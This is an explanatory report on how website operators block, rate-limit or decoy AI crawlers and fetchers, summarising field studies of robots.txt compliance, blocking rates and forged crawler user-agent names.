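For a lasting refusal, 403 is the most accurate choice. A 401 suggests that a password would help, and a 410 means the page is gone, which is untrue if people can still read it. A 404 can hide a page's existence, but there is no reason to do that for a public article. Chen and colleagues found that 403 made up 82 percent of the refusals they received when using AI crawlers' names, while timeouts made up 7 percent and 402 made up 3.9 percent.

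Google's crawlers treat all 4xx codes except 429 as a sign that the content does not exist, and they ignore any text sent with the error. Some AI agents do use that text. When Chen and colleagues gave language models the block pages that sites had sent to AI bots, the models used them to answer users' questions. A short, plain message with the 403 is therefore safer than a page full of unrelated text.

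### How AI fetchers react to a refusal

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how AI services react to errors. They put test pages on two of their own servers, made the pages fail in different ways, and asked AI services about them through the companies' APIs. Each web address contained a tag for the service, so the researchers could recognise its requests even when the user-agent string was false. They ran the tests between September and November 2026. The table shows how many requests reached the server for each question.

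| Server's answer | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirects (number followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

OpenAI's fetcher retried after a 500 but stopped after a 403 or 404, broadly in line with the standards. An operator who refused it with a 500 would therefore get several times as many requests as with a 403. Anthropic's fetcher stopped after one failure, whether the status was 500, 403 or 404. xAI's fetcher normally sends about six simultaneous requests per question, whether or not the page fails, so its high request counts after a 403 are not all retries.

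A server can add a Retry-After header to an error to specify how long the client should wait, but no service in the study acted on it. The services also kept a record of failures, so a page can stay missing from AI answers for a while after the operator lifts a block.

A 403 on robots.txt would affect only one of these three fetchers, Claude-User, which read the file before its first page request. The researchers saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User and none that they could attribute to xAI.

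All three are user-triggered fetchers. There appears to be no comparable test of training crawlers such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. They may behave differently, since they have no user waiting for an answer and can come back the next day. An operator can get some evidence from the server's log by counting how often each training crawler requests the same address again after a 403.

### Rate limiting

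A rate-limiting server counts a client's requests and refuses only those above a set number, usually with a 429 or a 503. This is useful against overload but does little to keep pages out of a training set. At the 30 requests a minute used in one of the previous section's examples, a crawler can still collect 43,200 pages a day and copy a 10,000-page site in under six hours.

How the server counts requests also matters. A limit per network address fails against a client that spreads its requests widely, as xAI's fetcher does across more than a thousand networks. A limit per crawler name catches only crawlers that state their names. Either kind of limit should exempt robots.txt. nginx's limiter sends a 503 by default, and an operator who changes this to 429 without exempting robots.txt could unintentionally give a crawler permission under RFC 9309 to fetch everything.

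An operator can also ask a crawler to slow down. Anthropic supports the "Crawl-delay" line in robots.txt, which is not part of the standard:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Crawl-delay: 1
```

The Crawl-delay value in robots.txt usually means the number of seconds to wait between requests. ClaudeBot can follow it only if it can read the file.

The right codes for slowing Googlebot are 429, 500 and 503. Google (2023) complained that site owners and some CDNs were using 404s and other 4xx codes for this, and warned that these remove pages from search. According to Google's guide to reducing its crawl rate, a significant number of 429, 500 or 503 responses slows crawling of the whole hostname, including pages that work normally. Google recommends this only in emergencies, for a few hours or one to two days. A rate limiter meant for AI crawlers can slow Google's crawling of an entire site if its pattern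 also matches Googlebot. Crawling speeds up again once the errors stop, but there is no defined time for this, according to advice quoted in Search Engine Journal.

### When errors last

Search engines eventually stop listing pages that keep returning errors. Google removes an indexed page that returns a 4xx code other than 429, and gradually visits it less often. After a 429 or a 5xx code, it keeps the page in the index at first and drops it if the error persists. PPC Land's *Google updates crawling infrastructure documentation with new technical details* quotes Google's warning that using these codes for longer than one to two days may harm a site's appearance in its products. According to 2019 advice collected in Lumar's *5xx errors*, Google could treat a page that returned server errors for a week much like a 404 and remove it, but would check occasionally whether it had come back.

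Even a permanent error may not stop the requests. One site owner told Search Engine Journal that Googlebot had made about 2.4 million requests in 30 days to one page address with varying query strings, although it had returned a 410 for about two months. The site had accidentally published many versions of the address, so Googlebot may have been trying each one as a new page. This is only one case, but it gives operators concerned about load a reason to check the log after choosing a code.

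If an operator blocks AI crawlers, these rules matter only when a search crawler receives the same response, for example because a pattern is too broad. A 403 sent only to GPTBot does not affect a page's place in Google's index.

### 402 and paying for each crawl

The web's designers reserved 402, "Payment Required", for future use, and for decades few sites sent it. In July 2025, Cloudflare began using it for a scheme called pay per crawl. At launch, a site owner could set one price per request and choose whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it.

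When a crawler requests a page that carries a charge, Cloudflare answers with a 402 and a header containing the price. The crawler can repeat the request with a header accepting that price, or include the most it will pay in a header on its first request. If the crawler accepts the price, Cloudflare sends the page with a 200, records the charge, bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site. Crawlers must sign their requests cryptographically so that an impostor cannot run up a bill in another company's name.

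For a crawler whose owner has no payment arrangement, a 402 works like a 403, except that it also offers access for a price. The site's owner loses nothing by making the offer if the alternative was a refusal. But the price is per fetch, and a company can use a fetched page many times. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a page they fetched for another, so the publisher is paid once and cannot tell how many answers the copy served. Likewise, a company that fetches a page for training can pay once, keep the copy and use it for several models.

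### Decoy pages

Instead of refusing, a server can answer with a 200 and send the crawler something other than the real page. Iocaine, the nonsense generator from the previous section, does this. Nepenthes is a similar tool, known as a tarpit because its generated pages link to more generated pages and keep a crawler busy. Some operators also hope to spoil the training data, which is the aim of the Poison Fountain project.

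Even among people who oppose AI, few are interested in decoys. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 931,640 Reddit posts for tools and actions against AI and counted 39 mentions of tarpits and 64 of Poison Fountain, compared with 953 mentions of tools that alter images to disrupt training. These counts measure discussion, and a site owner may well run a tarpit without posting about it.

Popular sites also change their content based on the visitor's name much less often than they refuse the visitor. Chen and colleagues found altered pages on 3.2 to 4.6 percent of sites when they used the names of AI bots, and on 2.9 percent when they used the name of an invented bot, so AI names could account for a difference of at most 1.7 percentage points. Some of the changes were harmless, such as sending a finished page to crawlers that cannot run the scripts a browser would use to assemble it. In one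 commercial case, a major news publisher sent AI bots pages with a bank's sponsored text, which neither browsers nor Googlebot received.

A decoy can cause more trouble than a 403. It arrives with a 200, which means success, so the crawler gets no signal that the operator objects. If a broad pattern also catches a search crawler, the search engine may index the nonsense as the site's own content. Google's systems pass any content received with a 200 to the next stage of processing. A person whose browser matches the pattern gets a false page with no error message, and may believe it.

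A decoy meant for a training crawler could put false statements about a business into a chatbot's answer if the rule also matches a user-triggered fetcher such as ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues studied pages that sites had replaced with different ones for AI bots. They had six language models answer questions from the bot's copy and from the browser's copy, and a separate model judged whether the two answers would leave a user with materially different information. They did so 31 to 60 percentage points more often than answers based on two ordinary browser copies of the same page.

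Decoys also use more server capacity than refusals. The server has to produce and send each page, and a tarpit may hold connections open to slow the crawler. Decoys appear in the log as 200s, so the operator can no longer find gaps in a blocking rule by looking for successful requests from listed crawlers.

An operator who still wants decoys can limit the damage by putting them in a separate folder and disallowing it in robots.txt for all crawlers, so that crawlers that obey the file never reach them. The decoy rule must not apply to /robots.txt itself, because a crawler that received generated text there would find no rules and could treat the whole site as open. User-triggered fetchers that ignore robots.txt could still fetch the decoys, so the operator should refuse those fetchers by name with a 403.

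## Asking and blocking compared: two field studies of 2025

A site owner needs a server rule mainly to block crawlers that ignore robots.txt. In 2025, two American teams published measurements of how well crawlers comply with the file. Liu and colleagues concluded that most crawlers from large AI companies respect it. Kim, Bock and colleagues, in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found much less consistent compliance and called it risky to rely on robots.txt to prevent unwanted scraping. The two teams' results mostly agree on the crawlers that both observed.

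### Two closed test sites

Liu and colleagues built two small websites with text, images and links. The first site's robots.txt disallowed every crawler with an asterisk rule, while the second's disallowed individual AI crawlers by name. The team linked to both sites from pages it controlled, such as personal homepages, and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

Of the nine AI crawlers that visited the sites, seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, read the file but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The researchers could not explain that visit, since they had not asked ChatGPT to make it.

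They identified the visitors by network address as well as by name. If a company published no addresses, they searched the web for other site owners' reports of the same crawler coming from the same small block of addresses.

The results cover only crawlers that visited the sites, and 12 of the 21 real crawler names on the team's list never appeared in the logs. The two sites were also obscure and had little content worth taking, so good behavior there is only moderate evidence that a crawler would behave well on a newspaper's archive.

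In November 2024 the team tested AI assistants by asking them to open the sites. ChatGPT's fetcher and Meta's both read robots.txt first and then stayed out. Meta's documentation lists Meta-ExternalFetcher as the name for such visits, but the fetcher identified itself as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent. Meta's training crawler also used the name Meta-ExternalAgent, so an operator who blocked that name at the server would also have blocked some visits made for users of Meta's assistant.

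Smaller services obeyed robots.txt much less often. OpenAI lets outside developers publish customized versions of ChatGPT, known as GPT apps, and some of these fetch pages through the developer's own crawler. Liu and colleagues told each of the top 5,000 apps in a public directory to fetch a page from a test site. They then merged crawlers that shared a network address or a domain, which left 23. Twenty of these never requested robots.txt, one usually skipped it, one tried to fetch it but failed because of a bug, and one read and obeyed it.

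The team told these 23 crawlers apart by their domains and addresses rather than their user-agent strings, so a blocklist of well-known crawler names may also miss them.

### One university site, four versions of robots.txt

Kim and colleagues work at Duke University and had access to the logs of 36 of its websites. Over 40 days in February and March 2025, they identified 130 self-declared bots, meaning bots whose user-agent string contained a known name. For the main experiment they chose one site that bots visited often and changed its robots.txt every two weeks:

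- The base version, which the site already used, let bots go everywhere except three addresses.
- Version 1 allowed the same pages but asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests.
- Version 2 closed the site except for one folder, /page-data/.
- Version 3 closed the whole site.

At the university's request, versions 2 and 3 exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and bingbot.

The researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that followed the rules. When the whole site was closed, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant. A bot that requested the file four times and other pages six times would have scored 40 percent. Under version 2, requests for the open folder also counted. For the delay, the researchers measured the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. A bot that made only one request scored 100 percent.

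The table gives average scores by category, in percent. Busier bots count more in each average. The categories come from Dark Visitors, which calls training crawlers "AI data scrapers".

| Category | 30-second delay | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0 | 13.1 | 100.0 |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0 | 35.2 | 77.1 |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5 | 67.3 | 34.8 |
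| Fetchers | 92.7 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Headless browsers | 3.6 | 27.8 | 1.1 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 80.9 | 37.2 | 9.4 |
| SEO crawlers | 64.5 | 83.2 | 63.9 |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7 | 36.5 | 18.6 |
| Other | 48.6 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| All | 61.8 | 31.4 | 26.1 |

SEO crawlers, which gather data for tools that help sites rank in search, had the best overall record. Headless browsers, which run without a window and are popular with scrapers, had the worst.

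Kim and colleagues concluded from the bottom row that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. However, a bot that fetches one page an hour would meet a 30-second delay without ever reading robots.txt, and the researchers point out that several bots already kept to the delay under the base version. ClaudeBot's timing, for example, did not change significantly when they introduced the delay.

Training crawlers, by contrast, complied more on the fully closed site than under either of the milder rules. Much of their remaining noncompliance came from Bytespider, which scored 2.8 percent on the closed site, while GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 100 percent.

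Nine of the 34 bots examined during the delay test never requested robots.txt. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 never did.

Other crawlers read robots.txt too rarely to notice a change promptly. On three other Duke sites, the team found that fewer than 40 percent of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers requested the file at least once in every week of the study, although the standard advises against using a copy for more than a day. An operator who closes a site through robots.txt may therefore wait more than a week for some crawlers to notice, whereas a server rule applies to the next request.

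### Why the two studies give different impressions

Six AI crawlers appear in both sets of results. The percentages are their individual scores at Duke.

| Crawler | Liu and colleagues, closed sites | Kim and colleagues, closed site | Kim and colleagues, one folder open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Obeyed | 100% | 30.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Obeyed | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Obeyed | 100% | 100% |
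| ChatGPT-User | Obeyed when the team asked ChatGPT to visit | 100% | 13.1% |
| Applebot | Obeyed | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| Bytespider | Disobeyed | 2.8% | 0% |

On fully closed sites, the two studies' results differ only for Applebot. Duke's robots.txt may explain the difference. Apple's documentation says that if a site's robots.txt names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot. Duke's file let Googlebot in and did not name Applebot. On the test sites of Liu and colleagues, one file contained only an asterisk rule and the other disallowed Applebot by name, so Applebot could not fall back on Googlebot's rules in either case. Kim and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. If this explanation is right, Applebot was following its published rules, and an operator who wants to admit Googlebot but not Applebot has to name both.

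The studies also counted different bots. Liu and colleagues studied AI crawlers, and most of those that reached their sites belonged to large companies that publicly promise to obey robots.txt. The Duke averages also include programming tools such as python-requests, which anyone can use to write a scraper. These tools do not check robots.txt unless the programmer makes them, and python-requests scored 0.7 percent on the closed site. That score is weak evidence of whether GPTBot obeys robots.txt, but it matters to an operator who wants to keep out all scrapers.

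The two teams also checked identity differently. Kim and colleagues attributed each request to the crawler named in its user-agent string. Their logs scrambled IP addresses to protect privacy, so they could not check the addresses against the companies' published lists. They could still see which network each request came from, and they estimated that forged names explained some, but not all, of the noncompliance.

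The scoring method made the Duke results look worse. Liu and colleagues judged whether a crawler obeyed, while Kim and colleagues calculated a percentage from all its requests over two weeks. If a crawler took several days to notice the new file, every page it fetched in the meantime would lower its score. This could partly explain GPTBot's 30.5 percent with one folder open, but the study does not break the scores down by day.

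Both studies indicate that in early 2025 an operator could keep GPTBot or ClaudeBot off a whole site with two lines in robots.txt, but had to block Bytespider at the server. The server could block it because its requests included its name in the user-agent header.

### ChatGPT-User on a partly closed site

ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt at Duke when the whole site was closed, but mostly ignored it when one folder was open. Cui, Zha and colleagues report a similar case in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a paper from a computer security conference in October 2025. They set up an nginx server whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except in a folder called /better/. On 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. According to the server's log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt, received it successfully (status 200), and fetched the forbidden page in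 the same second.

The results of the three studies are consistent with ChatGPT-User obeying robots.txt rules that blocked a whole site but not rules that blocked only part of it. None of the teams tested this directly. The question is now mainly historical, because OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five websites that disallowed ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT answered between 36 and 60 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the site, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT-User had visited the sites. But a price or a film's rating can also appear elsewhere on the web, so the server log is much better evidence of a visit.

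In a third test, the researchers checked whether the models could reproduce disallowed text. They collected sentences from sites that disallowed several AI companies' crawlers, gave a model one sentence and asked it for the next. The commercial models received 1,796 sentences published before 10 May 2023. Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original wording in 112 cases, Claude 3 Haiku in 95, GPT-4o mini in 65 and Cohere's Command-R in 33.

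Some of these models had probably learned the text, since a few answers reproduced even stray formatting. But the prompts for the commercial models also listed words from the real next sentence that the answer had to include, and other words it had to avoid. The researchers showed that their method for open models produced no false matches on a set of known texts, but that method worked differently.

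Even a genuine match does not show that a crawler disobeyed robots.txt. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, three months after the cut-off date for the sentences, so a company could have copied the pages before the site could disallow its crawler by name. Cui and colleagues add that the text may have come through a licensing deal or a purchased dataset.

### How many sites refused crawlers in 2024

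Liu and colleagues also estimated how many popular sites blocked AI crawlers at the server. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 with an automated browser that sent an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. The team excluded the 1,487 sites that did not return a normal page, because it could not tell whether they blocked AI crawlers specifically or all automated visitors.

The researchers then visited the remaining sites again with the same browser, first as ClaudeBot and then as anthropic-ai, an older name associated with Anthropic. They compared the status codes, connection errors and reply lengths with those from the first visit. If only the length differed, they checked by hand whether the page was a refusal. They chose Anthropic's names because the company did not publish its crawlers' addresses at the time, so a site that wanted to block them had to rely mainly on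 the user-agent string.

By this test, 1,433 of the 10,000 sites (14 percent) refused both names, or about 17 percent of the sites that had admitted the ordinary browser. Only 35 of them also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

Liu and colleagues took this to mean that many sites used active blocking instead of robots.txt. General bot protection could also explain it. The team found that Cloudflare's "Definitely Automated" setting blocked ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai along with curl, python-requests and other common tools. An operator who turned it on to stop scrapers would have blocked Anthropic without making any decision about AI, and would have had no reason to mention Anthropic in robots.txt.

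As an estimate of how many sites refused at least one AI crawler, 1,433 is a lower bound for several reasons:

- Some of the 1,487 excluded sites probably blocked AI crawlers too.
- The test covered only two names from one company, so a site that refused GPTBot and admitted ClaudeBot did not count.
- A site that recognized crawlers by network address would not have reacted to a false name sent from a university.
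- A site could also have used browser fingerprinting, which does not depend on the name.

Repeating the test today could also overstate blocking, because a site that checks Anthropic's published addresses may refuse only imitations of ClaudeBot.

### Cloudflare's one-click block in 2024

In 2024 Cloudflare introduced a switch for blocking AI bots, which even non-paying customers could use. It did not publish which bots the switch covered, so Liu and colleagues worked it out. They put their own site behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under the names on their AI list and another 590 user-agent strings from a public collection, each once with the switch off and once with it on.

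The switch blocked 17 AI agents, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Bytespider, PerplexityBot and ChatGPT-User. It covered 12 of the 21 real crawlers on the researchers' own list. Some of the gaps, such as OAI-SearchBot and Applebot, made sense for a site that wanted to stay visible in search. But the switch also let through Meta-ExternalAgent, so a customer who trusted it to stop AI training would still have supplied pages to Meta.

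Few large sites used the feature. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 2,018 were behind Cloudflare, and the team determined the setting for 1,875 of them by comparing responses to several user-agent strings. Of these, 107, or 5.7 percent, had turned the feature on. Among those 107, 24 percent also disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, compared with 12 percent of the other Cloudflare sites. Sites had reason to use both, since control tokens such as Google-Extended work only in robots.txt.

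These figures describe a new product in its first months. Cloudflare has since changed both its default settings and the choices it offers.

### News sites and later figures

*Is Misinformation More Open?*, the October 2025 study, used a similar test on 2,863 reputable news sites and a smaller group of misinformation sites. It used simple requests instead of a full browser. It repeated the ordinary visit at the end and discarded sites whose response had changed for reasons unrelated to the name.

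Of the reputable sites, 24.8 percent refused ClaudeBot, 18.0 percent refused anthropic-ai, and 16.9 percent refused both. Liu and colleagues' rule, which required a site to refuse both names, would therefore have missed about a third of the sites that refused ClaudeBot.

Of the reputable sites that refused both names, 47.3 percent also disallowed both in robots.txt. That is far above the 2 percent that Liu and colleagues found among popular sites, which suggests that many news publishers chose deliberately to block. The misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often, at 25.6 percent, but of the 56 that refused both names, only one disallowed them in robots.txt. General bot filters could explain much of that blocking, though the study did not test for them.

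The October 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues also found active blocking on only a minority of popular sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites data from July 2025 to January 2026 in which nearly seven times as many sites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Googlebot. DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3 percent let all ten through, according to Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026). That test concerned bots in general.

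Estimates of how many sites disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt depend heavily on which sites a study includes and how it counts them. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 12 to 14 percent of the largest sites in their long-term sample, and 8 to 10 percent of the others, completely disallowed at least one AI crawler. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites and could read robots.txt on 6,368. Of those, 16.8 percent disallowed GPTBot and 17.8 percent disallowed CCBot, but only 6.7 percent disallowed OAI-SearchBot.

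AnswerIndex first reported 25.2 percent for GPTBot. It included 715 sites that answered its request for robots.txt with a 401 or 403, counting them as closed to every crawler. It corrected the figures four days later because the standard lets a crawler treat such a site as unrestricted.

Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, examined 11,100 popular sites for *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026). It found that 12.7 percent disallowed at least one AI crawler by name and another 27.2 percent disallowed all bots with an asterisk rule. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues, who found such a rule on fewer than 2 percent of their popular sites in 2024. The 12.7 percent figure is easier to compare with other studies and better reflects decisions about AI.

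In Zyte's breakdown by industry, 64 percent of newspapers disallowed an AI crawler by name, compared with 2 to 3 percent of sites in fields such as transport and utilities. The rate is similarly low among startups. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, found that 3.2 percent of 569 startup sites disallowed a training crawler in October 2026, while 82.1 percent had no robots.txt or one that named no AI crawler.

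Some publishers use a block as a starting point for negotiation. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites in Liu and colleagues' sample removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, June 2026) reported that Reuters and Time had begun to block AI bots by default and admit only approved ones.

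### Who is able to block

Large publishers have staff who can edit robots.txt and configure a server, but their rules still often have gaps. Cui and colleagues found 98 websites whose terms of use prohibited AI training. Only 43 completely disallowed GPTBot. None disallowed all 13 of the training-related crawlers and tokens in the study, and 18 left all 13 unrestricted. In a larger sample, 1,583 sites completely disallowed GPTBot but gave full access to CCBot, whose copies AI companies also use. The academic publisher Elsevier ran one of these sites.

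Simple mistakes also left sites open. In 74 files, the operator had written "Disallow: *" instead of "Disallow: /". The weather.com file had this error in its rule for GPTBot, and a common robots.txt parser read it as allowing GPTBot to fetch a page the operator had meant to block.

Operators also need time to learn a new crawler's name. Cui and colleagues used archived copies of robots.txt to measure how quickly popular sites reacted. The median site that added GPTBot did so 27 days after OpenAI's announcement. For anthropic-ai, which had no official documentation, the median was 209 days after a crawler catalogue first recorded the name.

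Individual creators have less control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who shared their work online, about two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. More than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. The team recruited through artists' own networks, so the respondents may have been more worried about AI than other artists.

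Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it on their site. The most common reason was that they did not know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

The team examined 1,182 personal sites belonging to members of two American artists' associations to see how much control their web hosts allowed. More than 78 percent used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. The researchers tried the settings themselves and found them confusing.

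Squarespace offered a single switch for AI crawlers, but only 17 percent of its customers in the sample had used it. Squarespace promised in the switch's description that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only added ten names to robots.txt. The list included anthropic-ai and Claude-Web but not ClaudeBot, so an artist who turned on the switch had not asked Anthropic's main training crawler to stay away.

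For most of these artists, only the hosting company could refuse a crawler at the server. Weebly refused ClaudeBot and Bytespider by name, and ArtStation and Carbonmade showed a puzzle to all automated visitors. ArtStation's customers could not edit its robots.txt, which did not disallow AI crawlers, so an artist who read only that file would not have known about the protection.

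## Forged crawler names: the scanners that posed as ClaudeBot

A server rule that blocks ClaudeBot by name blocks every request containing that name, whoever sends it. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that records unwanted traffic on sensors around the internet, found that in the summer of 2026 automated scanners unconnected to Anthropic used ClaudeBot's name while searching web servers for passwords and access keys.

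### What GreyNoise found

Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise's sensors received requests from 824 network addresses under six AI crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly, so a server that read only the user-agent string could not tell the scanners from the real crawler. GreyNoise also describes a wider group of scanners that used 13 names from eight companies. It links the 824 addresses to only six of those names, although PPC Land attributes all 13 to them.

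The scanners were looking for files that a careless operator might have left accessible through the web server. They most often requested .env, a file where an application keeps its database passwords and other secrets. The scanning software made millions of requests for such files, some of them under names other than ClaudeBot. GreyNoise saw only the requests, so it does not know whether any site sent a file, and it does not say who ran the scanners.

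The network addresses were the best evidence of forgery. All four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on any of the lists. In the same weeks, thousands of sessions under ClaudeBot's name came from Anthropic's published addresses. The real ClaudeBot never requested a password file. It requested robots.txt more than any other path, at 12 percent of its traffic, whereas the scanners never requested robots.txt under any of the six names.

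GreyNoise treats missing robots.txt requests as a general warning sign. They are weak evidence on their own, because some genuine bots also skip the file. For example, the tests of AI fetchers in late 2026 recorded no robots.txt request from the real ChatGPT-User.

Requests under all six names also had the same fingerprint, a pattern in how a client composes its requests that identifies the software. Four competing companies are unlikely to run identical crawlers. Each name also appeared in almost the same number of requests, as it would if one program were working through a list.

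The scanners used the name Google-Extended in 263,849 sessions. Google-Extended is a robots.txt token that no Google crawler sends as its user agent, so whoever chose the names did not check them carefully. A server rule blocking that name would have refused these requests.

### Why a forger would use a crawler's name

As the curl test of a blocking rule shows, a user-agent string is only a claim about who is visiting. Forging a crawler's name is useful if the site treats that crawler better than an unknown visitor. For example, an operator may exempt an AI search crawler from a rate limit or firewall rule to keep the site visible in AI answers. If the exemption depends only on the name, anyone can use it. In *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot protection, suggests that forgers prefer the names of user-triggered fetchers for this reason. It adds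 that these fetchers visit whenever people ask questions, so forged requests blend in with real ones.

On ordinary pages, using a crawler's name is often a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that popular sites refused clients with AI crawler names far more often than a client identifying as Firefox, which only 0.5 percent of sites refused. Switching a refused client from an AI crawler's name to Chrome's eliminated 61 percent of the refusals.

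The scanners GreyNoise observed used the names of both browsers and crawlers. Over 90 days, the same software sent more than 1,500 different user-agent strings, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers. The crawler names may have been just a few more disguises.

### Two kinds of false name

An operator faces different problems when an unrelated program uses a crawler's name, as the scanners did, than when a crawler uses a browser's name.

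| | Stranger using a crawler's name | Crawler using a browser's name |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of crawler names | Refuses the stranger | Admits the crawler |
| Allowlist of approved bots | Admits the stranger if the name is approved | Admits the crawler, since browsers must get in |
| Server log | The visit appears under the company's name | The visit looks like a person's |

A blocklist works well against scanners that pose as a listed crawler. An operator who wants to refuse ClaudeBot loses nothing by also refusing an impostor, and doesn't need to tell the two apart. The blocklist would have stopped GreyNoise's scanners whenever they used a listed name, but not when they switched to a browser's name.

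A scanner can get past an allowlist by forging the name of an allowed crawler. GreyNoise therefore advises operators to add an address check to every rule that grants access or lifts a restriction based on a crawler's name. It also advises them to keep password files out of the folder that the web server publishes, which protects the files whatever name a scanner uses.

Forged names also distort the log. They make a company's crawler look busier or worse behaved than it is, and crawlers that use browser names inflate the count of human readers.

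### How often names are forged

HUMAN Security analysed two weeks of its customers' traffic in July 2025, covering 16 AI crawler names. It checked each request against the crawler operators' published user-agent strings and network information, and classed 5.7 percent as forged, or more than two million requests a day. Its customers may attract more scrapers than most sites, and the company sells protection against the problem it was measuring.

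Nearly all the forged requests used the name ChatGPT-User. HUMAN Security counted about 1.99 million of them a day, or 16.5 percent of all requests with that name. The rate was about 2.6 percent for MistralAI-User, 1.1 percent for Perplexity-User and, according to the company's chart, 1.49 percent for GPTBot.

Many of these forgers wanted the pages themselves. A luxury property listing on one site received more than 54,000 forged requests, which HUMAN Security thinks may have come from competitors monitoring the market.

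The ChatGPT-User figure depends heavily on OpenAI's address list. Almost all the requests classed as forged came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI shares with many other customers. More than 14,000 of them came from 40.84.221.0, which was not on OpenAI's list, though the list included 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239. HUMAN Security concludes that forgers chose addresses near the real ones to fool operators who check only roughly.

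However, all three addresses HUMAN Security gives as examples of this tactic end in 0, and some logging software replaces the last number of every address with 0 to protect privacy. If that happened here, some genuine requests would have looked forged. The company does not discuss this possibility. But the number of supposedly forged requests stayed steady from day to day while verified traffic rose and fell, which is more consistent with a separate program than with mislabelled visits from ChatGPT.

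Duane Forrester, a search consultant, found a much higher rate on his own new site. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, he reports that 27 of the 33 requests made in two weeks under the names of AI assistants' fetchers did not come from published addresses. Some of the 27 were for files such as secrets.yaml. Of 799 requests under Googlebot's name, 692 did not come from Google's addresses.

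Forrester warns against generalising from so few requests, and a single scanner could have sent all 27. A new site is also likely to have an unusually high share of forgeries, because scanners try any site they can find, while an AI assistant fetches a page only when it seems relevant to somebody's question.

A log study of a busier site shows why an operator should not count every unverified request as forged. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) analysed four weeks of requests to glasp.co, their company's site of YouTube summaries. Cloudflare marked the requests it had verified, and the researchers checked whether the others came from a network belonging to the crawler's company or to a cloud provider that company uses.

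| Name | Unverified | Unverified and from an unfamiliar network |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

About half of the ChatGPT-User requests were unverified, but nearly all of those came from a familiar network and matched the verified requests almost one for one. Watanabe and Nakayashiki think the log probably recorded a second request for each fetch, for a reason they could not determine. Most unverified Claude-User requests came from clouds that Anthropic uses, so either Anthropic or another customer of the same cloud could have sent them. The researchers could not tell whether the Perplexity-User requests were genuine.

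This site received few unverified requests under the names GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Other training crawlers' names may be forged more often. DataDome (2026) reports that Meta-ExternalAgent was the most impersonated AI name on its network in January and February 2026, ahead of ChatGPT-User. Its data come only from its own customers.

### A worked example: who ignored robots.txt?

Suppose a site's log contains 18,000 requests under AI crawler names. At HUMAN Security's average rate, the number of forged requests would be:

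18,000 × 0.057 = 1,026

The estimated number of forgeries depends heavily on which crawler's name the requests carried. If all 18,000 carried the name GPTBot, the 1.49 percent rate would give about 268 forgeries, compared with 2,970 at the 16.5 percent rate for ChatGPT-User.

A small share of forged requests can account for most of the robots.txt violations in a log. If all 1,026 forged requests ignored robots.txt, and the genuine crawlers ignored it in 1 percent of their 16,974 requests, or about 170 times, the log would contain about 1,196 violations. An operator who blamed the named companies for all of them would be wrong about 86 percent of the time.

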